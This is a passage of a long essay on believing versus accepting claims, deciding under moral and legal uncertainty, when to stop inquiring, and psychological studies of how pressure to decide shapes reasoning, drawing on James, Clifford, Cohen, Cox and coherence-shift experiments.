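Comte could have stayed undecided about the chemistry of the stars without harm, because nobody had to act on it. Other questions involve a choice. The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), calls a choice forced when a person cannot avoid taking one side of it. Whether to go out with an umbrella or without one is not a forced choice, since a person can stay at home. But James also imagines the explorer Fridtjof Nansen offering someone a place on an expedition to the North Pole. Anyone still undecided when the ship sails loses the chance to go, just as if they had refused.

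### Believing and acting

James used forced choices to defend religious faith. He held that people may let their hopes and feelings decide what to believe when a choice is forced and important, both answers seem to them like real possibilities, and the evidence cannot settle it. He argued that leaving the question open is also a decision based on feeling and runs the same risk of missing the truth. If religion is true and its benefits go only to believers, someone who waits for proof loses those benefits, just as someone who denies religion does.

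He was answering the English mathematician William Clifford, who in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner about to send out an old ship full of emigrants. The shipowner doubts she is safe, but he tells himself that she has survived many voyages and that Providence will look after the families on board. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. His rule is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

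James thought Clifford's rule came from an excessive fear of being fooled. People want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and someone who never believes anything avoids every error but learns nothing. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. But he agreed with Clifford about most of science, where nobody faces a deadline. He thought courts were different because they have to decide on the best evidence available at the time. A judge had once told him that few cases are worth much time, and that the important thing is to decide them on some acceptable principle and get them out of the way.

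James's argument works better for actions than for beliefs. A person can believe in God, disbelieve, or be undecided. James reduces these three to two by describing the choice as accepting a truth or going without it, which groups the undecided person with the disbeliever. Any question looks forced when described that way, even what the stars are made of. But a person really does either go to church this Sunday or not. James nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that "belief is measured by action" and that a religious belief would be superfluous if it made no difference to what people did.

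Clifford accepted that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify a belief, because acting is one way to get better evidence. So the two men could have agreed about the ship. Her owner had to let her sail that day or hold her back. He did not need to believe she was unsound to have her inspected, because even a modest chance that everyone on board would drown was reason enough.

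James has a stronger case for belief itself when believing something helps to make it true. He points out that a few robbers can rob a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If every passenger believed the others would resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. A brave passenger might resist without believing this, but most people probably need some confidence in the others first.

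### Acceptance

René Descartes dealt with the practical problem long before James. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he planned to reject every opinion he could find a reason to doubt, which he expected to take years. He wrote that somebody who pulls down his house to rebuild it needs another place to live in the meantime, so he gave himself a provisional morality. He would obey the laws and customs of his country and follow the most moderate opinions of sensible people. Once he had chosen a course of action, he would keep to it as firmly as if he were certain. He would also try to change his desires rather than the world.

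Descartes explained why he would keep to a doubtful course by describing travellers lost in a forest. They should pick a direction, even by chance, and walk straight rather than wander about or stand still. They may not come out where they wanted, but they will probably be better off than in the middle of a forest. This is good advice because almost any way out will do and people who keep changing direction may walk in circles, but it would be bad advice near a cliff. Descartes also intended to replace his provisional opinions when he found better ones, so a traveller who came to a signpost could change direction.

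The travellers act as if their direction were the right one, but they have no reason to believe it is. Philosophers now call this attitude acceptance. L. Jonathan Cohen, who invented the case of the rodeo spectators, did most to distinguish it from belief. Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* (2023) quotes his definition, in which to accept a claim *p* is to have or adopt "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that *p*" and to use *p* as a premise. In her example, a lawyer thinks her client is guilty but accepts that he is innocent while she argues his case.

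People can decide to accept a claim for practical or moral reasons, but they cannot believe it just by deciding to, since beliefs mostly follow the evidence. They can also accept a claim in one setting only. The lawyer may accept that her client is innocent in court but not when she has brunch with friends. By contrast, Soter notes that it would be very strange to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

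In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), Michael Bratman argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another. He imagines planning a building project for which each contractor can give only a range of prices. To decide whether he can afford to do all the work at once, he assumes that every bill will be at the top of its range. If he were betting on the total cost, he would guess lower. He has the same evidence in both cases, but running out of money halfway through the project would be much worse than having some left over.

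Cohen also applied the distinction to juries, arguing in *Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?* (1991) that a verdict should state what the jurors accept. This fits what courts ask of jurors. A juror who has heard an inadmissible confession cannot stop believing it on the judge's instruction, but she can leave it out of her reasoning. She can also accept that the prosecution has failed to meet the standard of proof and vote to acquit someone she thinks is guilty.

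Cohen held that people who accept some claims are committed to accepting whatever follows from them, which is not true of belief. This may explain why a jury that accepts each part of a claim, for example that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, has to accept the whole claim. But acceptance does not change the probabilities, so the whole claim can still be more likely false than true. Someone who accepts many uncertain claims and reasons from them all can reach a conclusion that is almost certainly false.

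Soter suggests that accepting a claim is like controlling an emotion. An angry person can stay angry and still keep the anger from affecting what they say. Similarly, the lawyer still believes her client is guilty, but she keeps that belief from having its usual effects on her reasoning. It would take experiments to find out whether people can keep this up without coming to believe what they accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* warns that philosophers define acceptance in radically different ways and dispute whether one attitude can do everything they want it to, but the cases of the lawyer and the builder are clear enough for most practical purposes.

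### Defending a view without believing it

If disagreement among experts obliges philosophers to stop believing their controversial views, they face a dilemma, which Zach Barnett describes in *Philosophy Without Belief*. They are irrational if they keep believing these views, but seem insincere if they defend them without believing them.

He first considers Sanford Goldberg's proposal that philosophers can "speculate", which means regarding their view as more likely than not while admitting that the evidence falls short of what belief requires. This is difficult when a question has more than two popular answers. If three theories of ethics each have the same number of equally able defenders, someone who weights every expert equally should give each theory a probability of about a third. They could not then think their own theory more likely than not.

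Barnett doubts that a philosopher must even consider her view the most likely to be true. Suppose you are on a team of five that has to answer a yes-or-no logic problem. Each member works alone, and then they vote in turn. Vi is right 90 per cent of the time, and you and the other three are each right 75 per cent of the time, all independently. You have worked out that the answer is yes, but Vi votes no. Before anyone else votes, the odds that she is right and you are wrong, rather than the reverse, are 0.9 × 0.25 to 0.1 × 0.75, or three to one. So you should think your own answer is probably wrong.

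On a five-person team that answers by majority vote, each member should vote for the answer they worked out, even if their teammate Vi disagrees. The team is right 90 per cent of the time if everyone copies Vi, but about 93 per cent of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, because the other four can sometimes outvote Vi when she makes a mistake. Barnett proposes that philosophers should likewise defend whatever seems right to them when they set aside what other philosophers think, though they can still take the disagreement into account in deciding what to believe.

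The example shows that a group can lose information when its members defer to one another. But the logic team votes at the end, and philosophers never do. Philosophers benefit from not deferring only if somebody later compares their arguments, or if debate gradually brings out the better ones. They are also much less independent of one another than the team members.

Will Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement* (2018), gives a different reason for defending a view one does not believe. He thinks researchers can "endorse" a theory partly because doing so helps the whole field to inquire. Suppose ten physicists agree that one theory has a 70 per cent chance of being right and its rival has a 30 per cent chance. If all ten work on the likelier theory, nobody will look for evidence that might support the other. It may be better for three of them to commit to the rival, develop it and defend it against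 critics. Unlike Barnett's philosopher, who reports where her own reasoning leads, Fleisher's researcher can also consider where another advocate would be useful.

In *Against Publishing Without Belief* (2024), Rima Basu objects that research communities do better when authors believe what they argue for in print. Academics already have strong incentives to exaggerate, because their careers depend on publication and journals favor new and surprising claims. She cites a study of medical and biological abstracts that found words such as "novel" and "innovative" had become almost nine times more common over four decades. Letting authors publish conclusions they don't believe would remove one of the remaining restraints on careless work.

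This worry is serious, but it applies less to Barnett's proposal than to publishing without belief in general. He distinguishes his philosophers, who defend only what their own thinking supports, from competitive debaters, who defend whichever side the organisers give them. He considers the philosophers' approach sincere enough. Basu also leaves some room for such views, since she defends belief "or any attitude characterized with commitment as its key aspect".

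The reply is convincing only if readers know that the author is defending a conclusion she may not believe. Nobody is misled when a lawyer says her client is innocent, because everybody knows that it is her job. Philosophy articles have no such convention, so readers may reasonably count the author as one more expert who thinks the conclusion is true. An author could avoid this by saying in a single sentence that she finds the argument the best available but thinks its conclusion only 40 per cent likely, though few philosophers do so.

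### Not knowing which theory is right

Judges regularly have to act on questions that philosophers leave open. In *¿Deben nuestros jueces ser filósofos?*, the Spanish translation of a lecture he gave in New York in 2000, Dworkin (2007) notes that a judge may have to decide whether a mentally ill defendant was responsible for a crime, whether someone's act caused an injury, or whether a fetus is a person with rights. Philosophers disagree radically about responsibility, causation and personhood, so a judge cannot look up the answers. Judges also have no time to train as philosophers, and Dworkin thought it would be a nightmare if Kant's philosophy dominated one federal circuit and Hobbes's another.

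Dworkin argued that judges cannot avoid philosophy by treating these words as technical legal terms, because lawmakers who exempt people from punishment unless they are responsible mean "responsible" in its ordinary sense. Precedent narrows a judge's choices, but new cases keep raising points that no earlier court considered. Dworkin advised judges to be open about the philosophical ideas they rely on and to think them through carefully. This seems right for hard cases, but most cases are easier. Under every serious theory of causation, a driver who runs over a pedestrian caused the injury, so the judge can decide without choosing a theory.

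Courtney Cox (2023), in *The Uncertain Judge*, gives an everyday example of the same shortcut. Somebody asks for your friend's secret to harm her. You can reveal it, lie, or say something true but misleading. You are sure that revealing it is wrong and that misleading the person is permissible, but only fairly sure that lying is permissible. If misleading the person would protect your friend as well as lying would, you should do that, because it is permissible whether or not lying is.

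The U.S. Supreme Court did something similar in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied part of Oracle's software, and the Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered such material, then ruled for Google because the copying was fair use. Google would have won whether or not copyright applied. Cox notes that people in the industry had been waiting decades to learn whether it does, and they still do not know.

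Cox mainly discusses cases where a judge knows the facts and the law but is unsure which theory of judging is correct, and the theories disagree about what to do. Cox argues that it would be a mistake for the judge to simply follow the theory she thinks most likely, because this ignores how much is at stake under each theory.

Suppose a judge gives theory A a credence of 0.6, meaning that she thinks it 60 per cent likely to be correct, and gives theory B a credence of 0.4. According to A, ruling X is better than ruling Y by 1 unit. According to B, ruling Y is better than X by 3 units. She can multiply each advantage by the credence:

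- Ruling X: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- Ruling Y: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

Ruling Y can be better than ruling X even if the judge thinks view A, which favors X, is more likely to be right than view B, which favors Y. If choosing X when B is correct is three times as bad as choosing Y when A is correct, Y is the better ruling whenever her credence in B is above 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The formula for the standard of proof has the same form.

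Cox applies this method to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court found racial segregation in schools unconstitutional. To rule this way, the Court had to abandon *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that had allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Cox imagines a judge, Diomedes, who is torn between three theories. Common law constitutionalism lets constitutional law develop case by case, as precedents wear out or circumstances change. Originalism follows what the drafters understood the text to mean. Natural law requires judges to overturn a sufficiently immoral precedent. Diomedes rates how right each possible decision would be according to each theory.

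| Theory | Credence | Abandon *Plessy* | Follow *Plessy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law constitutionalism | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Originalism | 0.7 | 3 | 6 |
| Natural law | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Total, weighted by credence | | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The judge votes to end segregation even though he is 70 per cent confident in originalism, which, as he understands it, implies that he should not. He does not have to give up originalism or pretend that it supports the result.

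But the margin is tiny. Cox notes in a footnote that if the 6 in the table were a 7, following *Plessy* would win by 5.3 to 4.7. She made up the numbers for illustration, and does not claim that the real justices reasoned this way or that the method is correct. A judge who wanted a particular result could easily choose numbers to support it. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumption the decision depends on, which in this case is how strongly originalism opposes the change.

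A deeper difficulty is that the theories may have no common scale. Theory A can rank X above Y, and perhaps imply that the gap is twice as large as some other gap, but it provides no way to compare its units with B's. Dividing all of B's numbers by three preserves its ranking and the proportions between its gaps, but reduces Y's weighted advantage from 1.2 to 0.4, so X wins. Some theories have no degrees at all and only class an act as permissible or wrong.

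Far more may be at stake in human conduct on one theory than on another. Rescaling the theories so that the best and worst possible acts are equally far apart on each would erase that difference. Cox thinks the most promising proposal so far comes from William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who would use weighted values where theories share a scale and a form of voting where they do not. In the vote, each theory ranks the options, and an option gets a point for every option ranked below it, weighted by our credence in the theory. In the choice between X and Y, X would win by 0.6 to 0.4, because the vote ignores how much is at stake.

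With more than two options, voting can favour a compromise. Suppose a third ruling, Z, is narrow enough for everyone to tolerate. A theory with a credence of 0.4 ranks the rulings X, Z, Y. Another with 0.35 ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third with 0.25 ranks them Z, Y, X. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, weighted by credence, X scores 0.8, Y scores 0.95 and Z scores 1.25. Z wins, although only the least likely theory ranks it first. Judges who disagree about first principles often negotiate a narrow ruling, and a single uncertain judge can use this method to reach one alone.

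Another problem with weighted values is that one extreme theory can determine the result. If theory A keeps its credence of 0.6, B's falls to 0.39, and the remaining 0.01 goes to a theory on which X is better by 1,000 units, X wins by 10.6 to 1.17. Almost all of X's score then comes from a theory that the judge thinks is 99 per cent likely to be false. If the stakes under the extreme theory were infinite, it could not be ignored at any credence above zero.

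Pascal's wager is the most famous argument of this kind. The seventeenth-century French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, however unlikely, because they could win eternal happiness and would lose very little. James objected that anyone claiming to be a prophet could make the same offer, and that people ignore such offers when the religion does not seem like a real possibility to them. His objection describes how people behave, but what seems possible to them depends heavily on their upbringing. Theorists have proposed ignoring very small credences or limiting how much any theory can count. Both proposals need a cut-off, and a theory just above it might still decide the case while one just below it would count for nothing.

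The judge may also be unsure which of these methods to use, and then unsure how to choose between methods. Cox replies that the same regress threatens every theory of decision under uncertainty, and people have still improved those theories. A judge can try several reasonable methods and scales. If they all lead to the same ruling, she does not need to know which is correct. If they lead to different rulings, she knows that the case is close, and she has a reason to look for a ruling that does less damage if it is wrong.

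### When to stop looking

A person who can put off a choice also has to decide how long to keep inquiring. Suppose a town plans to build a bridge at the northern of two sites. Engineers could test the ground for another month, but the town loses 3 units of value for each month without a bridge. There is a 10 per cent chance that the tests will show the southern site to be better, and moving the bridge would then be worth 50 units. The expected gain from waiting is 0.10 × 50, or 5 units, which is more than the 3 lost, so the town should wait. If the chance were below 6 per cent, the expected gain would be less than 3 units and the town should build now.

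The value of the tests depends on their chance of changing the decision. Tests that could only make the engineers surer of the northern site have no value for this choice, even if a geologist would learn a lot from them. New evidence can also mislead. If the tests have a 10 per cent chance of moving the bridge to a site that is better by 50 and a 3 per cent chance of moving it to one that is worse by 50, the expected gain falls from 5 to 3.5, which barely justifies the delay.

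Considering one month at a time can also be a mistake. Suppose the tests show nothing until they have run for six months, and then have a 50 per cent chance of changing the decision. One month of delay costs 3 and gains nothing, so a council that looked only a month ahead would build at once, even though the full six months cost 18 and have an expected gain of 25. The opposite mistake is to renew the delay every month on the same 10 per cent estimate after many months of tests have found nothing. Each month without a finding is usually a reason to lower the estimate.

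These sums assume that the town cannot correct its choice after building. Suppose it is opening a ferry instead, and can move the landing later. The engineers can keep testing while the ferry runs from the northern site. If they find that the southern site is better, the town will have lost a month of good service and the price of a new landing, say 8 units in all. With a 10 per cent chance of such a finding, waiting saves only 0.8 units on average and still loses 3 units. The town should open the ferry now and keep testing. The council can do this without making up its mind about which site is better, and on Friedman's account the engineers must suspend judgment on that question to keep inquiring into it.

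A worse permanent mistake can make waiting the better choice. If a bridge on the wrong site might collapse, with a loss of 200, even a 4 per cent chance of finding this out first is worth 8, so the town should wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a general version of this argument, about whether to develop a wild area. Development can be postponed but not undone, so the chance to use later information counts in favour of holding back, even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

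Court errors also differ in how hard they are to correct. Cox suggests that an error about patent procedure, which a regulation can easily fix, is less serious than an error about a fundamental right, which only a constitutional amendment can correct. A judge who is equally unsure in both cases has more reason in the second case to look further or to rule narrowly.

But waiting can do permanent harm too. James ends his lecture with a passage by the English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen, who imagines people on a mountain pass in snow and mist who will freeze if they stand still and fall if they take the wrong path. Suppose that until the bridge opens, people have to cross the river in small boats, and each month brings a 2 per cent chance of an accident with a loss of 200. That adds 4 to the expected loss from a month's delay, making it 7. The original 10 per cent chance of a reversal worth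 50 has an expected value of 5, so it no longer justifies waiting.

In the dispute over the NIH grants, any interim order risked a permanent loss to one side, so the justices had to compare the two harms before they knew who was right.

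## What pressure to decide does to human reasoning

The justices in the NIH case had to rule quickly on incomplete evidence. Such pressure could make people reason worse, if they bend arguments to reach an answer, or better, if it stops them from being vague. Philosophers who looked to the law for lessons have drawn both conclusions, and psychologists have tested parts of each.

### Philosophers on the law

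In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin examined the words people use to excuse their actions. He thought these words mark finer differences than philosophers usually notice. Suppose you go out to shoot your own donkey and kill your neighbour's instead. You shot it by mistake if you took it for yours, but by accident if the donkeys moved as you fired.

Austin recommended the law as a source of examples, because real cases are "more novel and more tortuous than the mere imagination could contrive". But he warned philosophers to be careful with lawyers' use of words. A court is under an "overriding requirement that a decision be reached", usually for one side or the other. It also has to fit each complaint under one of a limited number of legal headings and follow precedent. Austin thought lawyers therefore stretch ordinary words or give them technical meanings.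 Some ordinary faults, such as being inconsiderate, are too purely moral for a court to deal with.

He and H. L. A. Hart used to discuss one such case with their students. In 1874 a court at Shrewsbury tried Finney, an asylum attendant, for the manslaughter of a patient, Thomas Watkins. Finney had asked Watkins to get out of the bath so that he could run a clean one. A new attendant at the next bath asked Finney a question, and while distracted he turned the wrong tap. The hot water scalded Watkins to death. Finney's barrister called the death an accident but also argued about culpable mistakes and negligence, as if the words were much the same. Finney was more exact. He said that his attention had been drawn to the other bath, that he did not intend to turn on the hot water, and that he made a mistake in the tap.

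The jury acquitted Finney. The court had to decide only whether his negligence was gross enough for manslaughter, so the lawyers did not need to be precise about anything else. Their imprecision probably did Finney no harm, but his barrister would be a poor source for a philosopher trying to learn the difference between a mistake and an accident.

Queloz (2025), in *Law as a Test of Conceptual Strength*, reconstructs a more favourable view of the same pressure from an essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In injury lawsuits, courts put everyday ideas such as intention, carelessness and cause under unusual strain. More is at stake than in ordinary conversation, trained opponents attack every claim, and the easy cases tend to settle before they reach court. The judge also has to rule on the issue that decides the case. Williams thought that an idea that keeps holding up under these conditions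 is probably sound. He compared such ideas to microwave-safe containers, which keep their shape while their contents change.

Lawyers may dispute, for example, whether a driver intended to hit someone, what would show that he did, or whether his intention matters to the claim. Williams argued that these disputes are exceptions, and that in a steady stream of other cases everyone agrees that the defendant intended the result and that his intention is relevant.

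Queloz notes that an idea's strength in court may come from conditions found only there. Precedent, for example, can keep an idea in use without testing it. And if, as Austin complained, lawyers keep a word usable by stretching it, the idea that survives in court may no longer be the ordinary one. Williams's test therefore works best for words that courts still use much as everyone else does.

*O que uma reflexão sobre o direito pode trazer ao filósofo* (Perelman, 1962), the Portuguese translation of an essay first published in French, is about how people can choose reasonably without being certain. Chaïm Perelman, a Belgian philosopher, thought that Descartes and his successors had left no room for such choices. They expected reason to find the one correct answer, and treated any choice made without it as error. He accused sceptics of sharing this ideal, because they conclude from the lack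 of certainty that reason has failed.

Perelman thought the law offered a better model, in which people make imperfect but reasonable choices within existing rules. His example is an article of the Belgian Civil Code under which a person's lifetime right to use someone else's property ends at that person's natural death. The text seems clear, but lawyers would disagree about how to apply it if doctors learned to keep people in hibernation indefinitely. Some would insist on the wording, others would appeal to the rule's purpose, and a judge would have to choose. The judge could not prove the choice correct, but could give reasons that connect it to rules people already accept. The judge would not have to justify the whole legal system first, because under Perelman's principle of inertia nothing should change without a reason.

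This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a choice must be either proved or arbitrary. But it depends a lot on the existing rules, as one of Perelman's own examples shows. Poland's communist government kept most of the old statutes at first but told judges to read them in light of the new regime's aims. Judges could still give reasons for their rulings, but Perelman thought that people could no longer rely on the law and that the judges' role had become more political than legal. His argument also leaves open whether people who have to choose weigh the reasons fairly.

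### Quest against Smith

A software company called Quest is in financial trouble. Jack Smith, a dissatisfied shareholder, posts a negative message about its prospects on an electronic bulletin board for investors. The share price collapses and Quest goes bankrupt. It then emerges that Quest had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it. Quest sues Smith for libel.

Holyoak and Simon invented this case for *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999) and asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to judge it. Each side had six arguments, each paired with one from the other side.

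| Point in dispute | Quest's argument | Smith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The message was unfounded | It was well founded |
| Cause | The message ruined the company | Bad management ruined it |
| Motive | Smith acted out of spite | He wanted to protect other investors |
| Company rule | He broke a rule that he must notify management first | He complied with the rule |
| Free speech | Society should regulate speech on the Internet | Society benefits from free speech there |
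| Analogy | The Internet is like a newspaper, which libel law covers | It is like a telephone system, which libel law does not cover |

Before the students heard of Quest, they rated similar claims in short, unconnected stories about other people and companies, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A few minutes later they read the case, gave a verdict, and rated the arguments again.

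The main analysis of the first experiment covered 48 students. They split almost evenly, with 26 deciding for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three quarters rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The students did not know how the others had voted, but they had just read six arguments for each side.

Their ratings had also moved apart. Holyoak and Simon combined each student's ratings into one score from −5 to 5, where a positive number favours Quest. Before reading the case, students who would later decide for Quest averaged 0.37, and those who would decide for Smith averaged −0.20. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap had grown from 0.57 to 2.98. Psychologists call this a coherence shift, in which a person's ratings of the arguments change to support the conclusion they favour. For example, both groups at first thought the Internet was somewhat like both a newspaper and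 a telephone system. After the verdict, each group accepted the analogy that supported its own side and rejected the other.

Holyoak and Simon explain the shift by supposing that arguments and conclusions influence each other. A strong argument makes a verdict more attractive, and an attractive verdict makes the arguments for it look stronger and those against it look weaker. The process repeats until one side is clearly ahead. In a much simplified version, suppose a student rates three points at 2, −1 and 0, where positive numbers favour Quest. The ratings add up to 1, so she leans slightly towards Quest. If that leaning raises each rating by 1, without any new information, her ratings become 3, 0 and 1. They now add up to 4, so the case for Quest seems four times as strong as before.

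The growing gap does not prove this explanation, because the researchers sorted the students by their eventual verdicts. Someone who read the case and found Quest's arguments stronger would raise her ratings and then decide for Quest, which is how people are supposed to reason. Ratings on separate points also began to move together, which is more suspicious, because someone who thinks that Smith acted out of spite has no obvious reason to think that the Internet resembles a newspaper. Of the 21 possible pairs among the six points and the verdict, only two had a reliable positive correlation before the students read the case, and 20 did afterwards.

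Another experiment avoided the sorting problem by changing one fact. Thirty-two students read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism of companies he invested in, and another 32 read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. In the first group, 28 per cent decided for Quest, compared with 78 per cent in the second. On the points other than Smith's motive, which the new information directly concerned, the first group's score fell from 0.01 at the start to −0.71 after the verdict, while the second group's rose from −0.27 to 0.93.

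Part of this shift was reasonable. A man with a record of libelling companies is more likely to have posted an unfounded message, so students who read about his record had some reason to doubt that the message was true. But his record had nothing to do with whether the Internet is like a newspaper. Ratings of that analogy moved in the direction Holyoak and Simon predicted, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, as it was for free speech. The experiment is strong evidence that one fact can change how people see a whole case, but weaker evidence that it changes their view of unrelated points. It also gives some support to Gellius's reluctance to decide the loan case on character, because a judge who hears that one party is a liar may see all the other evidence differently, beyond what the lying justifies.

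The students' memories may have shifted too. In a smaller experiment, 19 students rated the claims, judged the case a week later, and after another week tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but their actual average had been −0.30. Those who had decided for Quest remembered theirs almost exactly. With so few students, this is only weak evidence. But if the effect is real, people cannot easily check whether a verdict has changed their view of the arguments, because they may not remember what they thought before.

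### Telling people not to decide

If the need for a verdict causes these shifts, people who do not have to give one should not show them. *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (Simon, Pham and colleagues, 2001) reports three experiments that tested this with the same lawsuit. Students rated the arguments at an extra point, after reading the case but before anyone asked for a final verdict.

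The students in the first experiment knew they would play the judge, but the instructions told them to wait because a prominent judge was about to decide a very similar case, and a conflicting ruling would confuse the law and embarrass them. Half the students stated which side they leaned towards before rating the arguments and half did so afterwards, but the order made no difference.

In the second experiment, the researchers said they were studying memory and asked the students to remember the main ideas of the arguments. They did not mention a judge or a verdict until the students had rated the arguments. The third experiment compared students who expected to judge the case, students who expected to hear a fuller account of it from another student, and students who expected to explain the arguments to another student. Ratings shifted by about the same amount in all three groups.

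| Instructions before reading | Students analysed | Gap before reading | Gap after reading | Gap after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before deciding | 47 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorize the arguments | 120 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Judge, hear more, or explain to someone | 157 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

The gap is again the difference between the average scores of students who eventually decided for Quest and those who decided for Smith. In the memory experiment it grew by 1.90, and about three quarters of that growth (1.41) came before anyone had asked for a decision. The verdict may have caused the rest, but by then the students had also spent longer on the case and rated the arguments once more. Another 25 students rated the first set of claims twice without seeing the lawsuit, and their ratings did not shift, so the cause was something about reading the case and trying to make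 sense of it.

Coherence shifts can therefore occur without a demand for a verdict, and people who withhold one are not necessarily protected. Wagner's juror Jane puts off deciding because she fears that an early opinion will colour how she hears the other witnesses. Waiting may help her, since she will hear them all before she votes, but it may not prevent a coherence shift, because the students who were told to wait also came to see the arguments as lining up on one side. A lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent without believing it may undergo the same shift, though these experiments did not test that.

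The experiments show that the distortion can start without anyone committing to an answer in public. The students who were memorizing the case may have privately made up their minds, but nobody had asked them to. A philosopher who reads both sides of a dispute to teach it is in much the same position.

Simon and colleagues limit their conclusion to complicated cases with evidence on both sides. They do not expect the same effect when the evidence clearly favours one answer, or when people are choosing what they like. The students they tested also had no stake in the result and no legal training. But other researchers have found similar shifts with different materials. Edward Russo and two colleagues gave people information about two products, such as backpacks, one feature at a time. People rated a feature more highly if it belonged to the product they were already leaning towards, even when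 nobody asked them to choose. In 2001 Kurt Carlson and Russo found that people called for jury service interpreted new evidence in favour of whichever side they thought was ahead.

In *A Third View of the Black Box* (2004), Simon reports that the shifts became smaller when experimenters asked people to seriously consider that the other side might have the better case. Anyone can do this with or without a deadline, and it takes more effort than waiting.

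### Wanting an answer

People also differ in their need for closure, which the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster define in *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996) as a desire for any definite answer rather than confusion and ambiguity. This need is partly a matter of personality, but noise, tiredness and lack of time can also increase it by making further thinking more unpleasant.

In their account, people with a high need for closure "seize" on the first information that suggests an answer, then "freeze", holding on to that answer and ignoring what comes later. In an experiment that Kruglanski published with Tallie Freund in 1983, people heard some good and some bad things about a job candidate and then judged how well he would do. Those who heard the good things first thought better of him. This effect was stronger when people had to hurry and weaker when they expected to explain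 their judgment to others.

In 1993, Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem tested the two effects by having people discuss a lawsuit in pairs and try to agree on a verdict. Only some of the people had read enough about the law beforehand to form an opinion. A noisy printer ran in the room for some of the pairs. The noise made people who already had an opinion harder to persuade and those without one easier.

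The printer noise was distracting as well as unpleasant, so participants may have kept an old opinion, or borrowed someone else's, simply because it was hard to think. But the researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment without the noise, where they used a questionnaire to identify people who generally dislike ambiguity. Motivation therefore seems to matter, although questionnaire scores may also reflect other differences.

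People can satisfy their need for closure by deciding that a question can't be answered. Wagner's physicist Agnes and the philosopher Comte both concluded that nobody would ever know the answers to their questions, and someone tired of a problem can settle on that conclusion as easily as on a yes or a no. An institution that accepts "it is not clear" would have to watch for this, just as one that insists on verdicts has to watch for people who accept the first plausible answer.

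### Judges with a deadline

Unlike the students in these experiments, who knew that no lawsuit depended on them, American federal trial judges decide real cases, and since the early 1990s they have had a deadline of sorts. Twice a year, at the end of March and September, the court system compiles a public list of every judge's civil cases more than three years old and motions pending for more than six months. Judges call it the six-month list. It carries no penalty, and since judges have their jobs for life and Congress cannot cut their pay, they could in theory ignore it.

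Miguel de Figueiredo, Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman found in 2020 that judges closed substantially more cases, and decided more motions, in the week just before each list than at other times. Their study used the records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a sample of motions for summary judgment, which the researchers read and classified. Such a motion asks a judge to decide a case without a trial because the important facts are not really in dispute.

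The list must be changing when judges decide, since lawsuits do not become easier to understand in the last week of March. It is harder to tell whether the list also changes what they decide, because a judge adds to the surge whether or not the deadline affected her reasoning. A judge who made up her mind in January and signed the order in March has met the deadline without reasoning any differently. Another may have stopped thinking about a difficult motion because the deadline had arrived.

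Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review one another's work, reports that the idea for the research came from Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge. She was concerned that the list leads judges to do things they otherwise would not, such as dismissing cases. Judges do have an incentive to dismiss, because either ruling on a motion to end a case clears the motion from the next list, but denying it leaves a case that may appear on a later one. De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman think many of the list's effects have been unfortunate, but the surge alone does not show that judges lean towards dismissal.

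Comparing motions filed just before and just after a cutoff could show whether the deadline affects rulings. A motion starts to count as waiting 30 days after it is filed, so a judge has about seven months to decide one filed at the end of August. One filed a few days later misses the March list, which gives her about thirteen months. Motions filed on either side of the cutoff should be equally strong on average. If judges grant those with the shorter deadline more often, or if higher courts reverse those decisions more often, the deadline has changed the results. Reversals are an imperfect measure because many losing parties never appeal, but this comparison would be much fairer than one between fast and slow judges, who may differ in other ways.

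The study is evidence about how much pressure it takes to get an answer. Publishing a list of late decisions was enough to make judges decide sooner, even though nobody could fire them for being late. The study also shows a weakness of measuring speed, since a count of the motions a judge has left undecided doesn't measure how carefully she decided the rest.

### Answering to somebody

The six-month list makes judges answer for how long they take. Judges also have to answer for their reasoning, because they usually publish it and the loser can appeal. Someone who expects to defend a judgment might think harder about it, which is probably the best argument that pressure improves reasoning.

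Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect, and when it makes them worse. They found that it produces more careful and self-critical thinking only under fairly special conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and entitled to ask for a justification, and it should care more about how people reached their judgment than about what they concluded.

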